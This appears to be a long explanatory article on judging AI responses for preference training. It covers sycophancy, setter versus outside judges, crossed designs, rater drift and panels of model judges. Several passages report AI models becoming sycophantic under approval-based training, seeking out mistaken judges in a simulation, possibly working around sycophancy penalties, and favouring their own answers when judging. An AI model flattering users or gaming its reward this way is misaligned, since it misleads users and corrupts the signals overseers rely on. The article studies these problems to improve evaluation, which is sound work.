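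A routine check could miss this. If 2 percent of conversations involve vulnerable users, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36 percent chance of seeing none of them. The simulation shows that training on approval can lead a model to seek out mistaken judges, but it can't show how often this happens in real products, because the researchers decided how the users would respond.

Sycophancy can also increase after training, when an assistant has more information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

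### When choices cannot reveal a bias

The October 2026 proof by Biechy and colleagues that choices alone cannot reveal some fixed biases rests on a simple model. A user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed probability μ. The user counts a real success as a success with probability *u*, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability *v*. To this user, the option appears to succeed at the rate

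$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

Take an invented student who chooses between two tutors and mistakes ease for learning. Lessons that work feel hard, so the student counts only 30 percent of them as successes. Lessons that fail feel smooth, so the student counts 80 percent of those as successes. Tutor A's lessons actually work 80 percent of the time, but feel successful only 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 40 percent of the time:

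| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lessons that work | 80% | 40% |
| Lessons that feel successful | 40% | 60% |

The student comes to favour tutor B, who is worse. A second student might perceive every lesson accurately but have tutors who actually succeed 40 and 60 percent of the time. Both students are equally likely to make any given series of choices, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell which student is mistaken, however long they watch.

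The proof follows the two students one lesson at a time. They start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to pick any given tutor. With that tutor, the lesson is equally likely to feel successful to both, so they are also equally likely to end up with any given set of beliefs. The same reasoning applies to every later lesson.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each outcome is either a success or a failure.
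- The bias stays fixed and does not depend on what the user believes.
- Both users start with the same beliefs and learn by Thompson sampling. At each step, they draw a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and pick the option with the highest draw.
- The observer sees the choices, but neither the real outcomes nor the user's impressions of them.

A developer may be able to change the last of these. For example, a developer could see from exam results that tutor A's lessons work better, but not from thumbs-up ratings, which are based on the student's impressions.

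Confirmation bias works differently, because the more confident a user is in an option, the more readily they read its failures as successes. Biechy and colleagues show that such a user can get stuck on a worse option forever. In a simulation with four options, the biased user's shortfall from always picking the best option was 17 times an unbiased user's after 1,000 choices.

An observer can expose confirmation bias by deliberately making the user's favoured option fail. An unbiased user notices the failures and switches to another option, while a user with strong confirmation bias counts them as successes and keeps choosing the same one. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two kinds of user fairly reliably. A gentler method, which interfered only when the user chose the option unprompted, took 27 rounds.

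Forced failures reveal nothing about some fixed biases. A user who sometimes overlooks a success but never mistakes a failure for one would register each forced failure just as an unbiased user would. The student in the example does mistake failures for successes, so sabotaged lessons would eventually reveal the bias, though the proof doesn't establish how many it would take. No one yet knows whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without interfering.

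Biechy and colleagues do not recommend sabotaging lessons. They expect 16 failures in a row would frustrate people or drive them away, and they argue that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They suggest low-stakes studies in which participants consent and can check the evidence against their beliefs.

### Whether an outside judge is independent

Hiring a different judge may not help much if most people would make the same mistake. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for language generation, warns that annotators who agree may all be wrong because of common biases in reasoning. The correlation ρ in the formula for missed flaws can therefore be high even when the setter and judge have never met.

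A confident tone, for example, can mislead people who had no part in setting the task. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer prompts in either an assertive or a cautious style. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious answers.

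Chi, Ganesan and colleagues studied a subtler failure in *What Users Cannot See* (2026). They collected 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each post three times, once in its default style, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Two other models scored how much each answer soothed the person, offered another way to see the situation, and endorsed the person's own interpretation. Both roles made the answers more soothing than the default. Answers given as a friend also endorsed more and reinterpreted less, while those given as a therapist did the opposite.

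The team then showed 90 of the answers to 94 adults in the United States, and each answer received about three ratings. By majority vote, these raters detected only 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both identified. They also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at an average of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

The study's raters were outsiders reading about other people's problems, despite its title, so it supports the objection that outside judges can miss what users miss. With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent. The two trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa = 0.40). Endorsement can also be the right response, for instance when someone really has been treated unfairly.

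None of these studies compares outsiders with the people who asked. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may be harder for its recipients to see, because people who think they are making sense find agreement appropriate. But its participants also rated other people's conversations, and the paper leaves the comparison to future work.

The objection is right that having someone other than the setter judge does not guarantee independent errors. It still helps, because even with a correlation of 0.5 between the two people's errors, the share of flaws that both miss is 12 percent, compared with 20 percent when the setter judges alone. A developer can lower that share further by choosing judges who draw on a different source of knowledge, such as clinical training or access to the original statistics. These judges still won't have the setter's private knowledge of what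 the task was meant to ask for, which can cause other mistakes.

### Penalising sycophancy with rubrics

Developers can also keep the same judges but give less weight to their approval of agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy: subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false premise. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.5 would bring agreement back to 30 percent. But somebody has to recognise that the premise is false, and a setter and judge who share the error can't do that.

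Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found a way to penalise sycophancy without knowing who is right. They used Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models to write a rubric of 329 criteria, including one for sycophancy. To score that criterion, a grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, has the model answer again and checks whether the substance of the answer changes.

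The team had three models rank responses according to the constitution, then fitted a weight for each of the 89 active criteria. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted reward favoured sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it. The team could see this weight and change it, whereas the problem could have gone unnoticed in an ordinary reward model. They then trained each model on the responses that scored highest under the changed reward.

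In the test, a user said they liked or disliked a text and asked the model to rate it out of five. Penalising sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The penalty also reduced the difference for written arguments, although the training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the grader's scores were imprecise. The rankings came from models instead of people, and the team selected from a fixed set of responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model under stronger training would find ways around the penalty.

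A rubric can also encourage sycophancy if its criteria reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to encourage it. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each value and another for its opposite. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

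The team trained a small Llama model separately on each rubric. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the rubrics for the values and 36.9 percent with the opposite rubrics, and it was higher with the value's own rubric for all 20 values. For 20 values picked at random, some rubrics led to more inappropriate agreement than their opposites and others led to less. The risk therefore depends on how a rubric defines a value, and a setter who mistakes agreement for support can write that mistake into the rubric.

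Removing the user's opinion and comparing the answers also misses some shared errors. If the agent itself has learned to put "an" before every vowel letter, it will write "an university" whether or not the user mentions the rule. The sycophancy score will then be zero, and the setter will mark the answer correct.

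## What the setter knows that an outside judge does not

People who judge answers to their own requests have information that no outsider can find in the text. This can include what the request meant, what the readers already know and, later, whether the answer worked. Suppose a teacher asks an assistant to shorten a letter telling parents that a school trip is cancelled. The teacher wants the letter to fit on a postcard, knows that the parents heard the reason by phone yesterday, and will see next week whether anyone turns up for the coach. An outside judge who knows none of this might prefer a version that keeps the reason and the apology.

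An outside judge has to guess what the setter knows, as InstructGPT's labellers did when they ranked answers to customers' prompts. Reading the prompt more carefully doesn't help if the missing fact isn't in it. This is a strong argument for letting setters judge, though how strong depends on what makes an answer good.

### What makes an answer good

For some tasks, the setter's satisfaction is the standard. Someone who asks for a limerick about their cat can't be wrong about whether it amused them. Satisfaction is harder to define when someone enjoys talking to a companion chatbot late into the night but regrets it the next morning. An outsider can't overrule either feeling, but a heart reaction given during the chat records only the enjoyment.

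For other tasks, the standard doesn't depend on the setter, but the setter has evidence about whether the work meets it. A programmer who asks for a bug fix, for example, can run the program. But a fix might stop the error message by skipping the faulty step. An outsider who hasn't seen the program run may then be the one who notices the problem, by reading the code closely.

On some tasks, the setter has neither advantage. For example, someone might ask whether a colleague left them out of a meeting on purpose. They know the office and the colleague, which can feel like evidence, but they don't know the colleague's reasons and may be too hurt to weigh other explanations.

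A single reply can raise all of these questions. If someone complains about a quarrel, only they know whether the reply comforted them, and they know more than an outsider about what was said in the quarrel. But they have no obvious advantage in judging whether the reply endorsed their interpretation, because that is a question about the text. Training may help more with that than having written the complaint. In the Reddit study by Chi and colleagues, the two clinically trained annotators agreed moderately about endorsement, while untrained raters hardly agreed (0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement).

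### Judging results for one's own searches

Some of the best evidence that setters can judge more accurately than outside judges, as measured against an independent standard, comes from web search. For *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) asked paid assessors to submit searches from their own Google histories and collected 23,530 searches. In later experiments, assessors saw two lists of ten results side by side and picked the one they would prefer if the search were theirs. Some of the searches were their own, but the screen did not show which.

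In five experiments, the researchers knew which list was better on average because they had made the other one worse. In one experiment, they removed the third word of the search, so the worse list for "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" came from a search without "Mastercard". In all five, the people who had made the searches favoured the better list more strongly than other assessors did.

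The owners might have recognised results they had seen before. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in two of the experiments both lists followed Google's top result with results ranked twelfth or lower, which few people would have seen. Missing answers are a bigger concern. The analysis covered only the 39 to 55 percent of searches for which both the owner and at least one other assessor had responded, and owners who responded may have cared more about their searches than those who didn't.

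A sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Outside assessors had previously rated it fairly negatively, but live traffic measurements were much closer to neutral. The owners' verdicts were also close to neutral, which suggests that the outside assessors had misjudged the change.

Part of the owners' advantage may be knowledge of the subject, which an outsider can also have. Chouldechova and Mease describe Bailey and others' finding that people who created search topics agreed more with outside experts than with non-expert outsiders. They also cite Voorhees's finding that using the people who created the topics as judges made no substantial difference to comparisons between search systems. Outsiders can therefore be good enough for comparing systems even if they misjudge many individual results.

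### Chats and emotions

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) found a similar pattern with social chatbots. The study used 1,920 existing conversations in which paid participants had acted out assigned emotional situations with four chatbots and then rated the conversations. Three outsiders then read and rated each conversation. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the participants' scores, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers compared average scores for each chatbot, the correlation was 0.97. A reward model learns from individual verdicts, so the lower figure matters more for training.

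The outsiders also disagreed with one another. On overall quality, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.11. With agreement α, the average of *k* raters can't be expected to correlate with anything more strongly than

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}}$$

For three raters and an α of 0.11, the limit is about 0.52. Correcting for this would raise the correlation of 0.32 to about 0.6. This is rough because it treats all disagreement among outsiders as random error and assumes the correlation used their average. But GPT-4, which had no more private knowledge than the human outsiders, reached 0.58 when it rated the same conversations. Much of the gap between participants and outsiders therefore seems to come from inconsistent ratings, not from facts only the participants knew.

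The participants were also not full setters, because the researchers had given them their situations. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real use. In that study, 39 workers held 314 conversations with GPT-4o or a Llama model. In half, the workers described an emotional experience of their own, and in the other half they asked about an assigned topic, such as the piano. Three outsiders then rated 96 of the conversations as if they had been the user.

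| Rating by users and outsiders | Correlation, emotional chats | Correlation, topic chats |
|---|---:|---:|
| How much they liked the conversation | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| How similar the chatbot's style was to the user's | −0.28 | 0.01 |

Only the 0.35 is statistically significant. Each column covers about 50 conversations, so the true correlation behind the −0.28 could easily be near zero. GPT-4o's style ratings were little better than the human outsiders', correlating at 0.17 with the users' ratings in both settings.

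In one conversation, a user described having their tax documents ready. The chatbot guessed first that something unexpected had come up, then that the user was cutting it close, and the user had to correct it. The user rated the similarity in style 2 out of 5, while the outsiders rated it 4, 4 and 5. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the outsiders focused on how the two styles converged later, while the user remembered having to adapt. The user may also have been annoyed by the chatbot's wrong guesses.

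That possibility complicates one of the study's main findings, that users' ratings of style correlated strongly with how much they liked the conversation (0.75 in emotional chats and 0.67 in topic chats). A familiar style may please people, but enjoying a conversation may also make them feel afterwards that the chatbot talked like them. A setter can therefore know that they liked an answer without knowing why.

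*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of meaning more directly, without any AI responses to judge. In the study, 123 social media users in the United States submitted a total of 729 of their own posts and chose the emotions in each from 27 options, or "neutral". Six outsiders labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these.

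The researchers measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of an author's labels that an outsider found with the share of the outsider's labels that matched the author's, and has a maximum of 1. Outsiders similar to the author scored 0.32, dissimilar ones scored 0.28, and a group of five AI models scored 0.40. The models' labels were no more likely to match the author's than the similar outsiders' labels were, but the models found half of the authors' labels, while the similar outsiders found 29 percent. Choosing judges who resemble the setters helped a little, but less than using models did.

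Many posts contained too little information for anyone to recover the author's labels. One author introduced a pet dove and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, but a reader could easily have chosen joy. Authors can also be unreliable about their own posts, some of which were up to a year old. Some authors labelled clearly emotional text "neutral", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check an author's label against what the author felt.

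### Vibe-testing

People often use their private knowledge to decide which AI model suits them. They try a few tasks from their own work and see which answers they like, a practice known as vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers about it in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026). Of those who answered, 82 percent had done it and 86 percent had found that a model felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When judging answers, 92 percent looked for correctness, 59 percent for clarity and 41 percent for how well an answer fitted their workflow. The volunteers came from social media and nearly all had technical backgrounds, so the figures don't describe ordinary users.

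The researchers also collected 40 published comparisons of models, in which people adapted both the tasks and their standards to themselves. They then built an automated version. It turns a short description of a user into a profile, rewrites programming problems as that user might ask them, and has AI models compare two answers from the user's point of view. The "beginner" was a student with little experience of Python who wanted clear, well-explained code. For 100 problems, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in these percentages of comparisons:

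| Version of the problem | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 8 | 91 |
| Reworded without personal details | 6 | 2 | 10 | 93 |
| Personalised | 77 | 55 | 43 | 58 |

Changing only the imagined user moved GPT-5.1's win rate on the original problems from 3 to 91 percent. GPT-5.1 often gave short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor. An outside judge who doesn't know whether the user is a beginner or an expert could therefore easily choose the less suitable answer, even if both programs work.

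Personalising the problem gave the same information to the models writing the answers. GPT-5.1 could evidently help a beginner once the request made clear that a beginner was asking. Its low score on the original problems was due more to missing information in the request than to a lack of ability. A setter's private knowledge has limited value for training because the reward model never receives it. If setters write down what they want, the agent, the reward model and any outside judge can use it.

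The size of the improvement depends on the setup. Two of the three judges, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, were also contestants. With their votes excluded, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose from 7 to 72 percent. It rose only from 4 to 40 percent when a Qwen model rewrote the problems and GPT-5.1 was not a judge, though GPT-OSS-20B still judged its own answers in that test. Adding one to three words, for example to ask for a "simple" function, raised the win rate from 3 to 16 percent.

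The judges in these comparisons were models playing characters that the researchers had written. No real beginners took part, and the models may exaggerate what beginners want. As a check, six graduate students judged some of the same answers on behalf of a beginner or an expert. Pairs of students agreed 94 percent of the time on the original problems but only 40 percent on the personalised ones, where the model judges agreed completely.

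The students called the work difficult and exhausting. Some skimmed long answers, and some found it hard to tell whether an answer met technical preferences they didn't share or understand. The sample included only eight personalised comparisons, and the researchers consider this part inconclusive. They had also chosen comparisons on which the model judges tended to agree, so the models' complete agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy. Still, the students' difficulties suggest that an outsider who is told about the setter may still not be able to judge as the setter would.

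### Careless votes

Knowing what a good answer would be is useless if the setter doesn't read the answers. Users who just want to get on with their work may click on either of two answers without reading them. Paid outsiders can be careless too, and Svikhnushina and Pu rejected a quarter of the assignments their outsiders submitted. But an employer can test paid workers and refuse bad work, while a chatbot company has less control over its users.

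To spot careless users, Cai and Li look at how often each one picks the better of two models. If μ is the share of people who would prefer model A's answer and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, then

$$P(\text{user picks A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose μ is 0.74 and a user makes 50 comparisons. A fully attentive user would pick A about 37 times, and a user who clicks at random would pick it about 25 times. If the two types are equally common, someone who picks A 37 times is almost certainly attentive. The probability that a user is attentive is about 86 percent at 33 picks and only 21 percent at 30. You can tell very little about a user from a few votes, but a long history can be informative.

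The real method also has to estimate how common different levels of attentiveness are. It starts with a guess, uses it to estimate each user's attentiveness, updates the guess from those estimates and repeats until the results settle. Votes alone may not be enough, because someone who picks A 60 percent of the time could be fully attentive when μ is 0.6, or paying attention a fifth of the time when μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen examples to estimate μ, so the method relies on outsiders to decide which users to trust.

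Cai and Li tested filtering out inattentive users in a simulation with 400 users who made 50 comparisons each. An existing reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on all the choices and another on those from the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive. Across four tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points. The best cutoff depended on how many users were careless, because removing too many users left too little data.

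Filtering did nothing when both answers came from the same model, because μ is then 0.5. The win rate stayed at 59 percent, compared with 67 percent when the researchers filtered by the users' true attentiveness. A very large difference between the models makes careless users easier to find, but the worse answers may then be too poor to be much use in training.

The method assumes that attentive people vote like the wider population. If most people prefer model A's long answers, a careful user who likes short ones may pick A only 40 percent of the time and look careless. Filtering could then remove the people whose preferences an outsider would be least likely to guess. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because all the simulated attentive users had the same taste.

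### Whose verdict to doubt

When the standard is the setter's satisfaction, a disagreement between the setter and an outside judge is normally a reason to doubt the outside judge. If an outsider finds the limerick dull, that doesn't show whether it amused the person who asked for it. There is reason to doubt the setter's vote if they didn't read the answers or later regretted their choice. An unusual preference isn't a reason to doubt the vote, though a developer may decide not to use it to train a model meant for everyone.

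When the standard is independent of the person who set the task, the better evidence should decide. A programmer who set the task and has run the code has a stronger case than an outsider who only thinks it looks wrong. But if the outsider points to a step that the new code skips, that counts against the programmer. Having set the task doesn't help the programmer then, because both people can examine the same code.

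When the setter and an outside judge disagree, giving the outsider the setter's information can often show who was right. If the outsider learns about the phone call to parents and now prefers the shorter letter, their first verdict was wrong because they were missing a fact. If they still object because the shorter letter gives the wrong date for the trip, the teacher has missed an error. Setters may also be too lenient with answers to their own requests, so a developer can't assume that every unexplained disagreement comes from the setter's better knowledge.

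When neither the setter nor the outside judge has good evidence, their disagreement doesn't count against either of them. A setter who was left out of a meeting may prefer a reply that blames a colleague, while an outside judge prefers one that calls it an oversight. Rewarding either reply would teach the agent to be confident about something neither judge knows. A better response would say that the reason is unclear and suggest asking the colleague, even if neither judge would have chosen it.

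## Separating the roles and measuring the difference

A second judge removes only the problems they don't share with the person who set the task. If an agency has trained two colleagues to reward long answers, having one judge the other's tasks won't correct that habit. A developer who separates the roles therefore has to decide how the two people should differ, then measure whether that difference changed the verdicts.

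### Degrees of independence

Suppose a worker at a data company asks an assistant which antibiotic to take for flu. The worker believes that antibiotics cure flu, which is wrong because they don't act on viruses, and prefers an answer that names a drug to one that corrects the mistake. A developer can choose a judge who differs from this worker in one or more ways:

- Different person: a colleague has no pride in the question, but may hold the same belief about antibiotics.
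- Different pool: someone at another company has had different training and different workmates. Plenty of people there may also believe that antibiotics cure flu, though.
- Different instructions: if both companies' guidelines reward answering exactly what the user asked, both judges have a reason to prefer the answer that names a drug. Guidelines that tell judges to check the premise remove that reason.
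- Different information: a pharmacist knows that the premise is false, and so does anyone with a reliable leaflet about flu in front of them.

A judge can differ from the person who posed the task in one of these ways without differing in the others. A pharmacist at the same company, working under the same guidelines, would probably still catch the error, while a stranger in another country with other guidelines might not. A dataset's description should therefore cover the judges' instructions and information as well as who they are and where they come from.

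A more independent judge may also know less about what the setter wanted. Li and colleagues had outsiders and AI models label other people's posts. These labellers had no stake in the posts, but their agreement with the posters' own labels ranged only from 0, which is no better than chance, to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa.

### Matching remedies to gaps

Each of the four gaps calls for a different remedy, and each remedy leaves other problems in place:

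| Gap | Remedy | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Quotas for missing kinds of task | Unreliable verdicts on the new tasks |
| Selection effect | Weighting scores to match actual use | Tasks that nobody sets, and mistaken verdicts |
| Confounding | Random assignment of tasks to judges | The task mix, and beliefs that the whole pool holds |
| Shared error | Judges with other knowledge | The task mix, and the setter's unstated intent |

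If a fifth of users' requests concern tax forms and none of a developer's 1,000 practice tasks do, the developer can set a quota and commission 200 tasks about tax forms. Quotas have to come before inverse propensity scoring, which only reweights tasks that already exist. But writers who have no tax problem of their own may invent tidier ones than users bring, and judges who can't read a tax form will still score the answers inaccurately.

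Random assignment gives every kind of task the same mix of judges, but it can draw only on the people in the pool. If the pool contains no patients, random assignment won't show what patients want. The judges will also still differ in taste, so an agent trained on their average judgment may serve some groups poorly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar got much of the improvement from a small share of mismatched examples, so a developer may not need to reassign everything.

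Judges whose knowledge differs from the setter's are expensive, so developers will want to use them on only a sample of cases. A sample made up only of cases where the setter and an ordinary judge disagree would miss the errors they share, because they agree on those. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, both people approved the same 12 flawed answers in every 100. An expert would see those 12 only if the sample included cases on which the two agreed.

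### The crossed design

To find out how much it matters that setters judge their own tasks, a researcher can have every judge score every setter's tasks. Suppose three people each write a set of tasks, an agent attempts them once, and the researcher saves the responses. All three people then mark each response as a success or a failure. These invented figures show the percentage that each judge marked as successes:

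| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Setter A's tasks | 90 | 78 | 75 |
| Setter B's tasks | 80 | 88 | 77 |
| Setter C's tasks | 76 | 74 | 85 |

The scores that people gave on their own tasks average (90 + 88 + 85)/3, or 87.7. The other six scores average 76.7, so the own-task difference is 11 points.

This figure does not depend on whose tasks were easy or which judge was strict. Let *m* be the overall level, *t* how easy a setter's tasks are, *g* how generous a judge is, and *d* the extra that people give on their own tasks. The score that judge *j* gives on setter *i*'s tasks is then

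$$S_{ij} = m + t_i + g_j + d\,[i=j]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the setter and the judge are the same person and 0 otherwise. Each setter and each judge appears once among the three own-task scores and twice among the six others. Both averages therefore contain the same average ease and the same average generosity, and subtracting one from the other leaves only *d*.

If judge A became stricter and took 10 points off every score, both averages would fall by 3.3 points and the difference would still be 11. The same would happen if setter C's tasks were harder and every judge scored them 10 points lower.

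Scores for a single setter have to be corrected for how generously that person judges other people's tasks. Judge A gave 90 on A's own tasks, 13.5 points above the other two judges' average of 76.5. But A is slightly generous in general. On the tasks that B and C wrote, A averaged 78, while the other judge who had not written the task averaged 75.5. Subtracting those 2.5 points leaves a difference of 11 for A. The same correction gives 9 points for B and 13 for C. If some judges skip some tasks, the simple averages no longer balance, and the researcher has to estimate task ease and judge generosity with a regression.

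Researchers already use crossed designs to study language models that judge one another's answers, and their results show how badly a simpler comparison can mislead. For *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of models, with each family judging answers from all four. No model judged its own answers, and when it judged its own family's, they came from a model of a different size. The simpler comparison is whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others. By that measure, the Qwen family favoured itself by 16.0 percentage points and the Yi family by −0.4.

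Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so the test had mostly measured the quality of the answers. Awuni and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. Keeping the answers fixed was enough because each judge had to divide one point of support between two answers, so no judge could be generous to both. A researcher who uses success rates also has to account for differences in how generous the judges are.

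An own-task difference does not necessarily distort training. If a setter adds 11 points to every response, the added points have no effect on a Bradley-Terry reward model, because it is trained only on which response is preferred. The added points matter if the developer trains on success marks or thumbs-up ratings, or if setters are more generous to some responses than to others. To check for uneven generosity, the researcher can show every judge the same pair of responses and compare how often setters and outsiders choose, for example, the one that agrees with the user.

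### A note of the setter's intent

The 11-point difference could mean that setters are too lenient, or that outsiders reject good responses because they don't know what the setter wanted. To help distinguish these explanations, each setter writes a note before the agent responds, saying what they want and why. For the cancelled school trip, the note would mention the postcard and the phone call to parents. New outsiders then read the note and judge the saved responses.

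If the own-task difference falls from 11 points to 4, about 7 points reflected knowledge of intent. The other 4 may reflect leniency or knowledge the setter didn't think to write down. The researcher can narrow this down with tasks that have an independent check, such as writing a program that either runs or doesn't.

The setter has to write the note before seeing any responses, because someone who has seen a response can easily persuade themselves that it is what they meant. The researcher should also choose at random which tasks come with a note. Otherwise, setters might write notes mainly for unusual tasks, which would make the notes' effect look larger or smaller than it is. Some outsiders could receive a note of similar length with no information about intent, to check whether extra reading itself changes verdicts.

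The design needs many tasks. With 100 tasks from each of the three setters, the margin of error on the own-task difference could be as large as 5 points either way, so the remaining 4 points might be chance. With 1,000 tasks each, the margin would be under 2 points. Even then, the result would apply only to these three people, and a claim about setters in general would need many more setters.

### Judges who become stricter over time

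Setters usually judge a response as soon as they see it, while outsiders may judge it months later. Standards can change in the meantime. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* measured such a change in 1,260,967 votes that Chatbot Arena visitors cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Each vote compared two models whose versions had not changed.

The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1 percent over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. If outsiders in a crossed design became stricter by 1.71 points a month and judged six months after the setters, their scores would fall by about 10 points. That would account for nearly all of the own-task difference in the example, even if setters had no special knowledge or leniency.

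Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, which was still 1.63 points a month after the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty. However, the records contain no prompt text, so nobody could compare votes on identical prompts. The same voters became stricter over time, and voters who joined later were stricter from their first vote, so replacing tired judges with fresh ones would not restore the old standard.

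People's choices between two answers were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend, even as "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Both results could occur if voters have a minimum standard and reject both answers when even the better one falls below it. That standard can rise without changing which answer is better. The data can't show whether voters wanted more from an answer or were reading more closely and noticing more faults.

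The rise was also similar across models, so it can be corrected. For each of 18 unchanged models, the researchers estimated the monthly change from contests that did not involve that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer can use the same method by keeping a few old models in the evaluation as frozen references. Saved prompts with saved answers would be a stricter reference, because a frozen model still receives new prompts.

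In a crossed design, the simplest precaution is to have setters and outsiders judge in the same week, in random order. If that is impossible, both groups can score the same saved answers whenever they work. If outsiders approve 80 percent of these answers in January and 74 percent in July, the researcher can add 6 percentage points to their July approval rate for other answers before comparing it with January's.

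A developer may not want to remove all of the change from training data, because users may really expect more than they did a year ago. But a pool of old and new thumbs-up ratings mixes two standards, and comparisons between two responses seem to stay reliable for longer.

### Taking tasks from deployment logs

Developers can also replace the setter with a record of what people have already asked an agent to do. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds tests from logs of agents at work. The developer describes an unwanted behaviour, such as retrying a failed command without reading the error message. A program searches the logs for likely cases, and a language model confirms them. The system then cuts each log just before the mistake and asks another model to write the next step.

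The system produced 107 tests with 4,125 items from 252,557 sessions of coding and general office work. Three models score each response from 0 to 5, and a response passes if its average score is at least 4. Nine leading models passed only 26.7 percent of the time on average. Their pass rate was 67.9 percent when the next command only had to be correctly formed, but 8.1 percent when they needed to check something before going on.

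Tasks from logs narrow the coverage gap because they come from people with work to do, but they are still a selected sample. Every item comes from a situation in which an agent had already gone wrong, so 26.7 percent is weak evidence of how often models behave well in ordinary use. The system also misses behaviour that a program can't find in a log and tasks that people never gave to an agent.

The roles also aren't fully separate. GPT-5.6 Sol helped write the scoring rubrics, sat on the panel of judges and was one of the nine models tested. Min and colleagues had two human annotators check a sample of 100 items, and both confirmed the unwanted behaviour in 84 percent of them. The panel agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. This is some reassurance about the panel overall, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own responses fairly.

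### Panels of model judges

A panel of models from different companies looks like a cheap way to get independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

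$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

In the main test φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. On two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

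Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people rejected. Still, unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 percent of the time in the main test, which matters to a developer who relies on them.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all the judges used one prompt. The equivalent with people is hiring from a different pool but keeping the same instructions. Taking more votes from one small model raised its accuracy on a set of comparisons only slightly, from 46.3 percent with one vote to 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. Kohli suggests looking for models that reason in different ways. Another possibility,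 which follows from the flu example, is to give the judges different information or tools, such as a reference book or the ability to run code.

### Models that favour their own answers

A model acting as a judge may have written one of the answers it is judging, which human judges in preference training normally haven't. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting self-preference with a crossed design. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one.

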